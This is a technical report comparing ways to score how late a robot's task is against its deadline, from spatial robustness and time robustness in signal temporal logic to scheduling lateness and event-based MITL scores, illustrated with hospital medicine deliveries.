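# Time robustness and lateness measures for scoring missed robot deadlines

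## Deadlines in temporal logic and the need for a lateness score

A lateness score is a number that measures how early or late a machine completed a task relative to its deadline. An ordinary deadline check records only whether the deadline was met or missed. Two fields, formal methods and scheduling theory, have worked on measuring by how much. Formal methods is the part of computer science in which researchers state requirements in logic and then prove or test that a system meets them. Its measures are based on temporal logics, which are languages for statements about what happens and when. Scheduling theory is the study of which job a machine should do next, and it defines "late" exactly.

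Suppose a hospital robot must bring a medicine to the bedside within 20 minutes of a nurse's request. A robot that takes 21 minutes fails, as does one that takes 35 or one that breaks down and never arrives. A ward that records only whether each deadline was met cannot distinguish a fleet that runs a minute late from one that never delivers some medicines. It also cannot distinguish an arrival at minute 2 from one at minute 20, although one more lift stop would have made the second late.

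Published evaluations of hospital robots use this kind of count. Siwek and Świetlicka (2026), in *A State Based Dispatch Controller for Hospital Delivery Robots*, simulated a delivery fleet on 33,079 transport requests from the University Medical Center Freiburg. The data held no deadlines, so they assumed 25 minutes for a specimen, 35 for a medication, 45 for instruments and 120 for supplies. Their main outcome was the fraction of requests that finished after the deadline or were still unfinished when the simulation ended. This fraction was 6.60 percent with human porters alone and rose to 6.98 percent when two robots were added. Neither figure would change if every late delivery had arrived an hour later. In the runs that fixed the porters' roster, every request was finished, so the 6.63 percent there consisted entirely of late deliveries, but the percentage does not measure how late they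 were.

*Deadline Semantics*, an essay on real-time computing, treats met-or-missed deadlines as a special case. It argues that in all but a tiny percentage of real situations, how long before or after the deadline an action finishes makes the outcome better or worse. The essay gives no count to support that proportion, but the medicine fits the description.

### Writing the duty down

Signal temporal logic (STL), which Maler and Nickovic introduced in 2004, is a formal language for requirements on quantities that change over time. Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026) give the standard construction in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*. A signal x records the state of the robot and its surroundings at each instant t. A predicate is a basic condition defined by a function μ of the state, and it is true at t exactly when μ(x(t)) is at least zero. For the predicate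 "delivered", μ can be half a metre minus the distance between the medicine and its place on the bedside table, so the predicate is true whenever the medicine is within half a metre of that place.

Formulas combine predicates using "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and operators that range over an interval of time. The following rules, called the Boolean semantics, determine whether a formula is true or false at each instant.

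| Formula | True at instant t exactly when |
|---|---|
| a predicate p | μ(x(t)) ≥ 0 |
| ¬φ | φ is false at t |
| φ ∧ ψ | φ and ψ are both true at t |
| φ ∨ ψ | at least one of φ and ψ is true at t |
| F[a,b] φ ("eventually") | φ is true at some instant from t+a to t+b |
| G[a,b] φ ("always") | φ is true at every instant from t+a to t+b |
| φ U[a,b] ψ ("until") | ψ is true at some instant t′ from t+a to t+b, and φ is true from t up to t′ |

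The robot's duty is F[0,20] delivered, with the minute of the request as t. Because the interval counts from t, the formula can be nested in a larger one. For example, G[0,480] (requested → F[0,20] delivered) covers every request in an eight-hour shift. "Until" adds a condition that must hold before delivery, so locked U[0,20] delivered requires the drawer to stay locked up to the handover. Definitions differ on whether the drawer must still be locked at the instant of delivery. The rule that Tumova and colleagues use allows it to open then, but *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Robust Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) requires it to be locked.

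An interval can start later than zero. *Clinical Pathways as Safety Specifications for Physical AI in Hospital Wards* (2026) uses a bounded "eventually" for drug responses. After a patient takes a pill, blood pressure must fall measurably between a minimum and a maximum delay. A fall that ends before the minimum delay does not count. The semantics return only true or false for any interval.

### Spatial robustness, and why its unit is the metre

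STL also has a numerical semantics. Spatial robustness, written ρ, is a score for how far the signal's values can change before the verdict on a formula changes. Its definition follows the Boolean rules one by one:

- ρ(p, t) = μ(x(t))
- ρ(¬φ, t) = −ρ(φ, t)
- ρ(φ ∧ ψ, t) = the smaller of ρ(φ, t) and ρ(ψ, t)
- ρ(φ ∨ ψ, t) = the larger of the two
- ρ(F[a,b] φ, t) = the maximum of ρ(φ, t′) over all t′ from t+a to t+b
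- ρ(G[a,b] φ, t) = the minimum of ρ(φ, t′) over the same instants

"Eventually" takes its score from the best instant, because one good instant satisfies it, and "always" takes its score from the worst, because one bad instant violates it. "Until" combines the two rules. For each candidate time t′, it takes the minimum of ψ's score at t′ and φ's lowest score up to t′, and its score is the largest of these minimums.

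*Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2019) states soundness as a theorem, meaning that the signal satisfies the formula if ρ is positive and violates it if ρ is negative. A score of zero is compatible with either verdict. When μ is exactly zero, the predicate p is true and ¬p is false, but both have score 0.

The size of the score also guarantees how far the signal can move without changing the verdict. *Robust Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications using Average Space Robustness* (2016) uses the term "robustness degree" for the signed distance between the observed signal and the nearest signal with the opposite verdict, and cites the result that spatial robustness never exceeds it in size. So if a delivery scores 0.3 metres, no displacement smaller than 0.3 metres can overturn the verdict, and the true margin may be larger. *Temporal Logic Resilience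 for Continuous-time Systems* (2026) proves that if the predicate functions are Lipschitz, meaning that they change at most in proportion to the change in state, then the whole score is Lipschitz too. For a distance to a fixed point, the constant of proportionality is one, so moving the medicine's entire path by at most a metre changes ρ by at most a metre.

These guarantees concern displacement in space, but a deadline needs a guarantee about time. Chen, Suo and colleagues (2025), in *Trajectory Optimization for UAV-Based Medical Delivery with Temporal Logic Constraints*, plan drone flights that bring blood to several hospitals, each with its own time window. Each hospital's score is a tolerance minus the drone's smallest distance from it during the window. They include this score in the planner's objective partly to encourage early delivery. But the score is the same whether the drone comes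 closest in the first step or the last, so it rewards closeness but not promptness. The same holds for the factory example in *Extending and Unifying the Fundamental Tasks of Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2026), where either one robot must reach a shelf within 60 seconds or a slower robot must do so within 40. The time limits determine which instants count, but the score is computed from signed distances.

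For the medicine the effect is perverse. Take three robots that miss the 20 minutes:

- The first is rolling down a straight corridor at 54 metres a minute, the speed that Siwek and Świetlicka assume, and arrives at minute 21. At minute 20 it is 54 metres away, so ρ = 0.5 − 54 = −53.5.
- The second reaches a locked door three metres from the bed at minute 18 and waits there until someone opens it at minute 35. Its score is −2.5.
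- The third breaks down ten metres from the bed at minute 12 and never delivers. It scores −9.5.

The delivery that came one minute late has the lowest spatial robustness of the three, well below the one that never came. The scores are calculated correctly, but they measure distance rather than lateness. Replacing the distance with a flag, +1 for delivered and −1 for not delivered, does not help, because every miss then scores −1 and the score again shows only whether the deadline was met.

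Buyukkocak and Aksaray (2022), in *Temporal Relaxation of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications for Resilient Control Synthesis*, address the same difficulty in planning. When a robot cannot satisfy a requirement, the common remedy is to relax the spatial part, so that the robot gets as close as it can in the time allowed. They point out that this may not help with a task such as handling an object in a fixed region. A bedside is such a region. Time robustness, an STL measure that dates from 2010, shifts the behaviour in time instead of space.

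### Lateness, tardiness and slack

Scheduling theorists measure how early or late a job finishes. In *Soft Real-Time Scheduling*, Erickson and Anderson consider a job that becomes available at time r, has its deadline at d and finishes at t. Its response time is t − r. Its lateness is t − d, which is negative if the job finishes early. Its tardiness is max{0, t − d}, which is lateness with negative values set to zero. If a nurse asks for a medicine at 9:00 with a deadline of 9:20 and it arrives at 9:12, the response time is 12 minutes, the lateness is −8 minutes and the tardiness is 0.

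The definition of slack is less settled. Torroni (2013), in *Real-Time Operating Systems M*, defines it as the deadline minus the finishing time, so the 9:12 delivery has a slack of 8 minutes. This report always uses "slack" in that sense. Florida State University's *Reference Model for Real-Time Systems* defines it as the time remaining to the deadline minus the time needed to finish the work, which is useful to a scheduler during a job but not for scoring the job afterwards. Siwek and Świetlicka use "remaining slack" for the time to the deadline at any moment, and their controller sends a robot only if the predicted trip fits within that time.

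Scheduling also uses a yes-or-no verdict. Dartmouth's *Scheduling Framework and Notation* lists an indicator U, which is 1 for a job that finishes after its due date and 0 otherwise, alongside lateness L and tardiness T. The indicator and average tardiness can rank two fleets differently. If one fleet makes one of its ten deliveries an hour late and the rest on time, it meets 90 percent of its deadlines and its average tardiness is 6 minutes. If another makes all ten a minute late, it meets none of its deadlines but its average tardiness is 1 minute. Stavrinides and Karatza (2025), in *Scheduling Data-Intensive Workloads in Large-Scale Distributed Systems*, list the share of tasks that finish in time and the average tardiness as separate objectives.

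Tardiness is lateness with early finishes counted as zero, and it is useful because early tasks can offset late ones in a total of lateness. The American Mathematical Society's *Machine Scheduling* shows this with three tasks that take 6, 4 and 5 units of time and have deadlines at 11, 5 and 14. In the order second, third, first, their latenesses are 4 for the first task, −1 for the second and −5 for the third, a total of −2. In the order second, first, third, they are −1, −1 and 1, a total of −1. The first order therefore has the lower total lateness, even though one task finishes 4 units late. Total tardiness is 4 for the first order and 1 for the second, which reverses the ranking. However, tardiness does not distinguish a task that finishes well before its deadline from one that barely meets it. Erickson and Anderson give this as a reason why some recent work sets bounds on lateness instead,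 since a lateness bound, unlike a tardiness bound, can show that a job must finish ahead of its deadline.

How bad a late result is depends on the kind of deadline. Buttazzo (2011), in *Hard Real-Time Computing Systems*, calls a task hard if a result after the deadline may have catastrophic consequences, firm if a late result is useless but does no damage, and soft if a late result still has some use. Low-level control of a critical component is hard, a video frame is firm, and the response to a keystroke is soft. Erickson and Anderson use only two classes and count video decoding as soft. A robot's 20-minute limit for delivering a drug could fall into any of Buttazzo's three classes, depending on the drug. It would be hard for adrenaline for a patient in anaphylactic shock, firm for a sedative for a scan that will go ahead without it, and soft for a painkiller.

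### Four deliveries

We can compare the measures with a single example. A nurse requests a medicine at minute 0, and the requirement is F[0,20] delivered. Time advances in one-minute steps, and the record ends at minute 60. Once the medicine is at the bedside, it stays there, so "delivered" changes from false to true at most once.

| Run | Medicine reaches the bedside | "Delivered" is true | Verdict on F[0,20] delivered |
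|---|---|---|---|
| A | minute 15 | minutes 15 to 60 | satisfied |
| B | minute 21 | minutes 21 to 60 | violated |
| C | minute 35 | minutes 35 to 60 | violated |
| D | never | at no minute | violated |

The 20-minute limit is stricter than the 35 minutes that Siwek and Świetlicka assumed for medication, but it is plausible. Across their Freiburg routes, the robot's travel time has a median of 8.83 minutes and a maximum of 22.12, excluding loading, handover and any wait for staff. "Never" for run D means not by minute 60, when the record ends.

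A usable lateness score should first be sound, meaning that it agrees with the verdict by putting A on one side of a known threshold and B, C and D on the other. Which side is positive is a matter of convention, and the conventions conflict, since positive robustness means that the requirement holds while positive lateness means that the job missed its deadline.

The score should also rank B above C and C above D. The verdict can't do this because it ties all three, and spatial robustness fails because its order depends on where each robot happened to be at its closest approach. Plain lateness ranks B above C but can't score D, which has no completion time. This ranking assumes a soft deadline, so the medicine in the example is best read as a painkiller that the patient still wants at minute 35. With a firm deadline, B, C and D would be equally useless. With some hard deadlines, D might even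 be the best of the three, and the slides in Torroni attach the motto "better never than late" to that case.

Last, someone on the ward should be able to understand the score's units. A score in minutes is clear if they know whether it counts minutes past the deadline, minutes by which the whole run could shift, or minutes for which the patient went without. A score between 0 and 1 also needs an explanation of what 1 means and who chose that meaning.

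## Time robustness: how far a behaviour can shift before the verdict changes

Time robustness measures how far a behaviour can shift earlier or later before the verdict on a formula changes. Alexandre Donzé and Oded Maler introduced it in 2010. It is measured in units of time, which are minutes for the hospital robot. Schön and Lindemann (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Robustness of Temporal Logic Tasks using Multi-Objective Reasoning*, explain that time needs its own score, rather than being treated as another spatial dimension, because the displacement a delay causes depends on the signal. A one-minute delay puts the robot 54 metres from where it would have been in the corridor, but makes no difference to its position while it is waiting at the locked door.

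### The definition in three steps

*Time-Robust Control for STL Specifications* (Rodionova, Lindemann and colleagues, 2021) restates Donzé and Maler's definition for discrete-time signals, such as one reading a minute.

The first step is to express the verdict as a number. The characteristic function χ rewrites the Boolean semantics as +1 where a formula is true and −1 where it is false.

The second step counts how long each predicate keeps its present truth value, once into the future and once into the past:

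- forward: θ+(p, t) = χ(p, t) × the largest τ ≥ 0 such that p has the same truth value at every step from t to t+τ
- backward: θ−(p, t) = χ(p, t) × the largest τ ≥ 0 such that p has the same truth value at every step from t−τ to t

The sign comes from the truth value at t, and the size is a number of steps. If a predicate is true now and stays true for two more steps, its forward value is 2. If it is false now and became false three steps ago, its backward value is −3.

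The third step combines these counts by the same rules as spatial robustness, replacing ρ with either θ+ or θ− throughout. "Not" flips the sign, "and" and "always" take the lowest value, and "or" and "eventually" take the highest. The rule for "until" is also the same. In an example from the 2021 paper, p is true at steps 3, 4 and 5 and false at step 6, while q is true at steps 3 and 4 and false at step 5. At step 3, p's forward value is 2 and q's is 1, so "p and q" scores 1 and "p or q" scores 2.

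Papers differ in how they use "left" and "right" time robustness. Rodionova and colleagues (2021) call θ+ the right time robustness, but in *Temporal Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications* (2022) the same four people call it the left. Both names make sense because θ+ is computed by counting to the right of t on the time axis, but it measures how far the signal can move to the left, meaning earlier. Here, "forward" and "backward" refer to the direction of counting.

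Both the forward and backward versions of time robustness are sound. Rodionova and colleagues proved this in 2021 and wrote that, as far as they knew, nobody had formally stated it before. As with spatial robustness, a value of zero can occur with either verdict, but zeros are much more common when time is counted in whole steps.

### The four deliveries in minutes

The duty is F[0,20] delivered, so the score is the highest value that the predicate "delivered" has at any minute from 0 to 20.

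In run A the medicine arrives at minute 15. By minute 20 it has been at the bedside for five minutes, so the backward value there is 5, and no earlier minute gives a higher one. This value equals the slack, because the medicine would still have met the deadline at minute 20 if the whole run had happened five minutes later, but would have missed it if the run had happened six minutes later.

Run C has to be read forwards. The medicine is absent from minute 0 to minute 34. The forward value is −34 at minute 0 and −14 at minute 20, since fourteen more minutes of absence follow minute 20. "Eventually" takes the highest value, so the score is −14. The lateness of run C is 15 minutes, one more than the size of the score, because the score counts the shifts that leave the verdict unchanged. A delivery fourteen minutes earlier would arrive at minute 21 and still be late, while one fifteen minutes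 earlier would be on time. In continuous time the score is −15, since every shift shorter than 15 minutes leaves the delivery late.

In run B, the medicine arrives at minute 21. It is absent at minute 20 but not after that, so the forward value at minute 20 is 0. In run D, the medicine is still absent when the record ends at minute 60, 40 minutes later, so the forward value at minute 20 is −40.

| Run | Arrival | Lateness | Forward value θ+ | Backward value θ− |
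|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | minute 15 | −5 | 45 | 5 |
| B | minute 21 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | minute 35 | 15 | −14 | 0 |
| D | never | none | −40 | 0 |

Neither column is enough on its own. The 45 for run A is the time from the medicine's arrival to the end of the record, so it would be 105 if the ward kept the record for another hour. Rodionova and colleagues show the same effect in a simple test. They used a planner to maximise the forward value of a formula of the same form, "eventually within 20 steps", over a horizon of 50 steps. The optimum was 49, the count from step 1 to the horizon.

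The backward column doesn't distinguish the misses. The record starts with the request at minute 0, when there is no past to count, so "eventually" gives B, C and D a score of zero. If the record started an hour earlier, all three would score −60, which measures only how long the medicine had been absent before the request.

Slack and lateness therefore come from different versions of the measure. For a delivery that met its deadline, θ− is how much later it could have been and still met it. For a missed deadline, θ+ is one step less than how much earlier the run would have had to be. A software tool that reports a single "time robustness" gives the slack or the lateness, depending on which version its programmers chose, and its manual may call that version left or right.

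### Shifting everything together, or each predicate separately

If a formula has one predicate, only that predicate can shift. With two or more, the predicates might all shift by the same amount, or each might shift by its own amount. In 2022 Rodionova and colleagues defined a separate measure for each case.

Synchronous time robustness, written η, is the number of steps forwards or backwards from t for which the verdict on the whole formula stays the same, regardless of the formula's structure. For the medicine, the verdict at minute −5 is the verdict on a request made five minutes earlier, which has the same effect as delivering five minutes later. Suppose the medicine was not at the bedside before the request. Run A still meets the deadline if the request comes at minute −5 but misses it at minute −6, so its backward synchronous value is 5.

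Their shift theorem for η is exact. If the synchronous value has size r, measured in whole steps, any common shift of up to r steps in the relevant direction leaves the verdict unchanged, and a shift of r+1 steps changes it. Each step of shift also reduces the margin by exactly one step. With one-minute steps, a delivery with a synchronous slack of 5 that starts two minutes late has a slack of 3.

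Asynchronous time robustness is the recursive θ from the previous section of the definition, with two small changes that they list: a supremum replaces the maximum so that the value always exists, and the counting step uses the predicate's truth value where, on their reading, the 2010 text used the formula's. *Time Robustness for Point-Based Semantics of Metric Interval Temporal Logic* (Silvetti, Compagnucci and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2010 measure differently, as the largest uniform shift of the entire trace, which is closer to η.

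The theorem for θ covers independent shifts. If |θ| = r, each predicate can shift by its own amount, from 0 to r steps, without changing the verdict, as long as all the shifts are in the same direction. This guarantee is stronger than the one for η, which covers only the case where all predicates shift by the same amount. Rodionova and colleagues accordingly prove that |θ| ≤ |η| for every formula.

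The drawer from the first section shows why the stronger promise is useful. The requirement locked U[0,20] delivered says that the drawer must stay locked until the medicine is at the bedside. Suppose the drawer is locked from before the request and opens at minute 15, exactly when the medicine arrives. The requirement still holds if the whole run shifts five minutes later, so η− is 5. But θ− is 0, because the requirement fails if the delivery slips by a minute and the lock does not. This could happen because the lock runs on its own timer, and the drawer would then be open for a minute before the handover.

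A zero is not always such a warning. Suppose the hospital's software records a handover as a momentary event, so that "handed over" is true only at minute 15, and the requirement is F[0,20] handed over. The predicate was false a minute earlier, so its backward value at minute 15 is 0. The value is not above 0 at any other minute up to 20, so the recursive score is 0. But the handover could have come five minutes later and still met the deadline, so the synchronous value is 5.

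This formula has a single predicate, so nothing in it can shift separately from anything else. The gap between 0 and 5 comes entirely from the recursion, which gives "eventually" a high value only if there is a minute at which the predicate is true and has been true for a long time. A momentary event has no such minute, even though a delayed event would still fall inside the window. Rodionova and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Their theorem for θ guarantees that shifts up to r are safe, but it does not guarantee that any larger shift is unsafe. In one of their examples, "p or q" has a forward value of 1 although it stays true for at least four more steps.

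Less extreme cases lose only part of the slack. If the medicine arrives at minute 15 and the patient swallows it after minute 17, "delivered" is true for minutes 15, 16 and 17, and the backward value is 2. The robot's score is therefore lower when the patient takes the medicine promptly. To avoid this, requirements for θ should use a condition that stays true once met, such as "the medicine has reached the bedside at some time since the request". Alternatively, the score can start from the event's timestamp, as Silvetti and colleagues' score does, which gives 5 here.

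This problem does not arise for misses. Rodionova and colleagues prove that θ and η agree whenever a formula built only from predicates, "or" and "eventually" is violated, with negation allowed only directly in front of a predicate. They prove the same for satisfied formulas built from "and" and "always". A single deadline is an "eventually" formula, so these results guarantee agreement on lateness when it is missed, but not on slack when it is met. The −14 for run C is therefore both its recursive and its synchronous forward value.

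The theorem for independent shifts covers shifts in the truth values of predicates, which need not correspond to shifts in physical things. For example, suppose the predicate is "the robot is within a metre of the nurse". If the robot runs two minutes late and the nurse does not, the minutes when they are close may not match the original ones shifted by any amount. Rodionova and colleagues show that the guarantee carries over to physical shifts when each predicate depends on only one group of quantities that shift together. In their example with three drones, each predicate concerns a single drone, whose altitude and velocity shift by the same amount. The drones can then run early by different amounts, within the score, without changing the verdict. The predicate "delivered" also meets the condition if the bed stays in place, because it then depends only on the robot.

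### Early and late at once

Both θ+ and θ− assume that all disturbances go the same way, but in a hospital a nurse can run early while a robot runs late. Suppose that a patient must not be alone at 10:00. A nurse is in the room from 9:58 to 10:00 and leaves before 10:01, and a robot is there from 9:59 to 10:02. The requirement is "nurse present or robot present" at 10:00. The nurse's backward value is 2 and the robot's is 1, so the backward score is 2. The nurse's forward value is 0 and the robot's is 2, so the forward score is also 2. Yet if the nurse runs one minute early and the robot two minutes late, the patient is alone at 10:00, so a planner who read these scores as a tolerance of two minutes either way would be wrong.

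*Combined Left and Right Temporal Robustness for Control under STL Specifications* (Rodionova, Lindemann and colleagues, 2023) uses the truth values in this example to motivate a two-sided measure, which changes only the counting step. A predicate's combined value at t is the largest τ for which the predicate keeps its truth value at every step from t−τ to t+τ, with the sign as before. This equals the forward or backward value, whichever is smaller in size. The min and max rules then apply as usual. At 10:00 the nurse's combined value is 0 and the robot's is 1, so the requirement scores 1. The patient still has company if each schedule moves by a minute in its own direction.

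The guarantee now covers any mixture of early and late shifts up to the size of the score. However, the score can be smaller, since the combined value is never larger in size than θ+ or θ−. The recursion has to start from the predicates because the combined value cannot be calculated from θ+ and θ− for the whole formula. In the example, both are 2 and the combined value is 1.

For a single deadline, this measure has an advantage its designers did not intend. If the record starts an hour before the request, with no medicine at the bedside, the four runs score 5, 0, −14 and −40. The measure gives the slack of run A and the forward values of the other three together, so nobody has to choose between versions. But the hour before the request is essential. If the record starts at minute 0, the backward count and the combined value of the predicate are both 0 at that minute, and "eventually" returns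 this 0 as the maximum. Every missed delivery then scores 0, whether it came at minute 21 or not at all.

In 2026, Schön and Lindemann restated time robustness as a two-sided margin on the signal itself. This margin is the largest number of steps by which every component of the signal can shift, each in its own direction, while the formula stays true. They allow only non-negative values, so their version measures the safety margin of a run that complied but not how late a failed run was.

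Their main argument is that a score in metres and a score in minutes, computed separately, overstate the robustness when read together. Suppose the robot sets the medicine down at minute 15, 40 centimetres from its proper place, and a nurse slides it into place at minute 18. The tolerance is half a metre. From minute 18, the medicine's position could be off by 0.5 metres without changing the verdict, so the spatial robustness is 0.5. The time robustness is 5 minutes. But the verdict could change if both disturbances occurred together. If everything happens five minutes late, the nurse's correction comes after the deadline at minute 20, when the medicine is still 40 centimetres off, with only 0.1 metres to spare.

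The run does tolerate 0.5 metres together with 2 minutes, or 0.1 metres together with 5 minutes. Schön and Lindemann define spatiotemporal robustness as the set of all such pairs in which neither number can rise unless the other falls. They note that the 2010 paper had already proposed computing time robustness at a fixed spatial level, which yields these pairs one at a time. A ward that wants to know how late its deliveries are doesn't need the whole set. The set matters more to an engineer who must decide how much sensor error and how much delay to allow in the same design.

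### Zero and never

Two weaknesses remain even for one task with one deadline.

Suppose a fifth delivery arrives at exactly minute 20. It meets the deadline with no time to spare, so its backward value is 0. Run B arrives at minute 21, misses the deadline, and has a forward value of 0. A ward has to take slack from θ− and lateness from θ+, so the two deliveries get the same score. The combined measure also gives both 0. This is consistent with the soundness theorem, which does not cover values of zero, but a usable lateness score has to distinguish the two deliveries.

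The defect is one time step wide. With a reading every second, run B scores −59 seconds, and only a delivery one second late still ties with one that was just in time. In continuous time, run B scores −1 minute, and a tie is possible only at the instant of the deadline. A ward limited to one-minute readings can print the verdict beside the score, or subtract one step from the score of every miss, which turns 0, −14 and −40 into −1, −15 and −41. I would be wary only of averaging the raw scores, because they understate the lateness of each late delivery by one minute, while the scores of punctual deliveries are exact.

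The score for run D depends on the length of the record as well as on the robot's performance. The −40 is the distance from the deadline at minute 20 to the end of the record at minute 60. If the ward had closed its record at minute 30, runs C and D would both score −10, because run C had not yet arrived by then. With a 24-hour record and still no delivery, run D would score −1,420. A delivery at minute 61 would also score −40 in a longer record, so run D's score shows only that the medicine was at least 41 minutes late, if it came at all. Statisticians call such an observation censored and record it as a bound rather than a value.

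The 2022 definition avoids the arbitrary number by letting time extend infinitely in both directions and allowing infinite values. A medicine that never arrives then has a forward value of −∞. This describes "never" more faithfully, but it requires knowledge that no finite log contains, and a single −∞ makes the whole fleet's average −∞. A ward that wants averages has to decide separately how to score a failed delivery, although a log that ends at minute 60 can make it seem that time robustness has already settled this.

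The end of the record can also distort scores for compliance. Rodionova and colleagues point out that a requirement to keep a speed limit at every step up to the planning horizon can never have a forward value above 0, because no steps remain to be counted after the last one. Joining requirements with "and" keeps only the lowest value, so this requirement would cap the whole score at 0. They removed the speed limit from the formula and imposed it as a fixed constraint.

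### Planning for a margin in time

Most work on time robustness since 2021 concerns planning rather than scoring. An engineer who can compute the margin of a run can also search for the run with the largest margin. The usual search methods do not work here because they follow the slope of a smooth function, and this score jumps from one whole number to the next. Rodionova and colleagues therefore write the problem as a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers.

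Their encoding gives each predicate a variable z at every time step, which is 1 if the predicate is true and 0 if it is false. Two counters run backwards from the end of the horizon. One adds 1 for each consecutive true step and resets to zero at a false one, and the other subtracts 1 for each consecutive false step and resets to zero at a true one. The forward value is the sum of the counters, less the contribution of the present step. In run C, the false-step counter is −1 at minute 34 and −15 at minute 20. Leaving out minute 20 gives −14, as before. Further linear constraints express the formula's minimums and maximums, and linear equations express the robot's laws of motion.

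In their first case study, a drone must stay at or above an altitude of 20 from step 20 to step 30, then at or below 10 from step 60 to step 70. The solver took 0.34 seconds to find a flight with a forward value of 23, so the drone could start up to 23 steps early and still complete its mission. In the second, two robots take turns visiting a region while each keeps to its own charging schedule. The best forward value was 14 steps. The program had 2,750 binary variables and took 49.69 seconds to solve. When they asked for a margin of exactly 5 steps instead of the largest possible, the time fell to 2.12 seconds. If a nurse is waiting for the planner to respond, a guaranteed adequate margin may be more useful than the largest one.

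The direction of the margin matters as much as its size. In 2023 Rodionova and colleagues had a simulated robot visit zone A at some step from 10 to 14 and zone B at some step from 19 to 23. They planned its route three times, using a different version of the score as the objective each time.

| Score that the planner maximised | Forward value | Backward value | Combined value | Computation time |
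|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 10 | 0 | 0 | 2.95 s |
| Backward | 3 | 6 | 3 | 4.78 s |
| Combined | 6 | 4 | 4 | 12.36 s |

The plan with the largest forward value reaches zone B at step 23, the last step allowed, and then stays there. It still works if it starts ten steps early, but fails if it is delayed at all. Someone who wants punctual deliveries and asks this planner for "time robustness" would therefore get a robot that arrives at the last moment. Maximising the backward value makes the robot reach both zones as soon as it can, which suits most deadlines. The combined objective takes longest to solve, but its plan is the only one of the three that tolerates a shift of four steps in either direction.

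If three robots may each independently be up to five steps early or late, a planner that checks every combination of shifts has to check 11³ = 1,331 of them. *Efficient STL Control Synthesis under Asynchronous Temporal Robustness Constraints* (2023) gives an encoding that avoids listing the combinations, and reports that it is more than ten times faster than a naive approach. The synchronous measure takes even less computation, as Rodionova and colleagues found in 2022. It needs only one pair of counters for the verdict on the whole formula, whereas θ needs a pair for every predicate.

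All these programs need a model of how the robot moves. Reinforcement learning, in which a controller improves by trial and error from a numerical reward, can do without one, but time robustness complicates it. The reward normally depends on the present state, whereas the score depends on how long a condition has lasted, so the controller's state has to include a clock and often a counter. For the medicine, a simple reward would be one point for each minute up to minute 20 that the robot is at the bedside. Run A earns 6 points, its backward value plus one, and runs B, C and D earn nothing. An earlier delivery would earn more, but after minute 20 the robot would gain no points by delivering the medicine at all.

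## Scoring timestamped events

Donzé and Maler's time robustness requires a truth value for "delivered" at every minute. Robots often log only events and their times, such as "requested" at 9:00 and "delivered" at 9:15. Silvetti and colleagues designed their 2026 version of time robustness for such logs. For a single deadline, it equals the schedulers' lateness with the sign reversed and doesn't require a choice between counting forwards and backwards.

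They represent a log as an event trace, a finite list of events in time order. Each event has a unique timestamp and a set of basic statements that are true of it. Run A is the trace (0, {requested}), (15, {delivered}). They write requirements in metric interval temporal logic (MITL), which has STL's operators plus a "next" operator (X) that refers to the following event. MITL's basic statements are true or false of an event and are not defined by a function μ. The duty is still F[0,20] delivered.

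### Checking only at events

Silvetti and colleagues check a requirement on an event trace only at the logged events, whereas a requirement on a signal applies at every instant in its interval. Foughali (2026) explains in *Revisiting the expressiveness of metric temporal logic* that lists of timed events suit actions, while signals suit conditions that hold for a while.

An event-based check of a lasting condition can miss a failure. Suppose a box must stay cold for 20 minutes after loading, and the robot logs "cold" at minute 0 and "warm" at minute 30. The requirement G[0,20] cold passes because the only event in the interval is "cold" at minute 0, but the box may have warmed up at minute 5. A check of an "eventually" requirement can also report a failure that didn't happen. F[10,20] cold fails on this log because the robot logged nothing between minutes 10 and 20, even if the box was cold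 the whole time.

One remedy is to assume that each statement stays true until the next event. Linard, Gautier and colleagues (2024) do this for an office robot in *Robust MITL planning under uncertain navigation times*. If the robot leaves the exit at step 0 and reaches its next waypoint at step 3, "exit" still counts as true at steps 1 and 2. This turns the log back into a signal, which they score with the synchronous measure η. The assumption is harmless for a robot's last known waypoint but risky for a box's temperature.

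The two ways of checking also differ in which requirements an engineer can express. Foughali proves that if several events can share a timestamp, each way of checking can express requirements that the other cannot, which refutes a result that had stood for twenty years. Silvetti and colleagues rule out shared timestamps. For finite traces without shared timestamps, an older proof that the signal-based reading is more expressive still holds.

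None of this matters much for a delivery deadline, which concerns the time between two events that the robot logs anyway.

### From distance to score

The score is built on a distance function d, which measures how far inside or outside its interval an event falls. For an event i at time tᵢ, such as the request, and a later event j at time tⱼ, such as the delivery:

- if the interval is [0,b], d = tᵢ + b − tⱼ
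- if the interval is [a,b] with a > 0, d is the smaller of tⱼ − tᵢ − a and tᵢ + b − tⱼ

The score of a whole formula, again written ρ, follows from d by recursion:

- A basic statement scores +∞ at an event where it is true and −∞ where it is false.
- "Not", "and" and "or" follow the same rules as in spatial robustness.
- For "eventually", take each event j from i onwards, find the smaller of φ's score at j and d, and keep the largest result.
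- For "always", take each event j from i onwards, find the larger of φ's score at j and −d, and keep the smallest result.
- "Next" takes the smaller of φ's score at the following event and d, or −∞ if the trace has ended.

"Until" works like "eventually" but also includes the lowest score of its first condition before j. Basic statements have infinite scores because moving an event in time cannot change its type. Every finite score therefore comes from d and has the same unit as the timestamps.

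In run A, the request event is not a delivery, so it contributes −∞. The event at minute 15 is a delivery, so it contributes the smaller of +∞ and 0 + 20 − 15, which is 5. The larger of −∞ and 5 is 5. The score for "eventually" also takes into account events outside its interval, so a late delivery gets a finite negative score.

| Run | Arrival | Lateness | Event-based score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | minute 15 | −5 | 5 |
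| B | minute 21 | 1 | −1 |
| C | minute 35 | 15 | −15 |
| D | never | none | −∞ |

The deadline here is tᵢ + 20, so the score is the negative of lateness whenever the medicine arrives. A positive score is the slack, and the absolute value of a negative score is the tardiness. A delivery at exactly minute 20 scores 0, which distinguishes it from run B even when the log records whole minutes. The signal-based score was 0 for both.

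This ranking depends on counting minutes. In *Timed Trace Alignment with Metric Temporal Logic over Finite Traces*, De Giacomo, Murano and colleagues (2021) instead score the repair of a non-compliant log by the number of events to add or delete. Runs B, C and D all score 1, since adding a delivery before minute 20 repairs each of them. Deleting the request also scores 1, and it removes the duty along with the violation.

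Like the signal-based −40, the −∞ for run D depends on when the record ends. The recursion treats the log as complete, so if the ward closed it at minute 30, run C would also score −∞, and that score would change to −15 when someone extended the log. A ward should therefore wait before it scores an open case.

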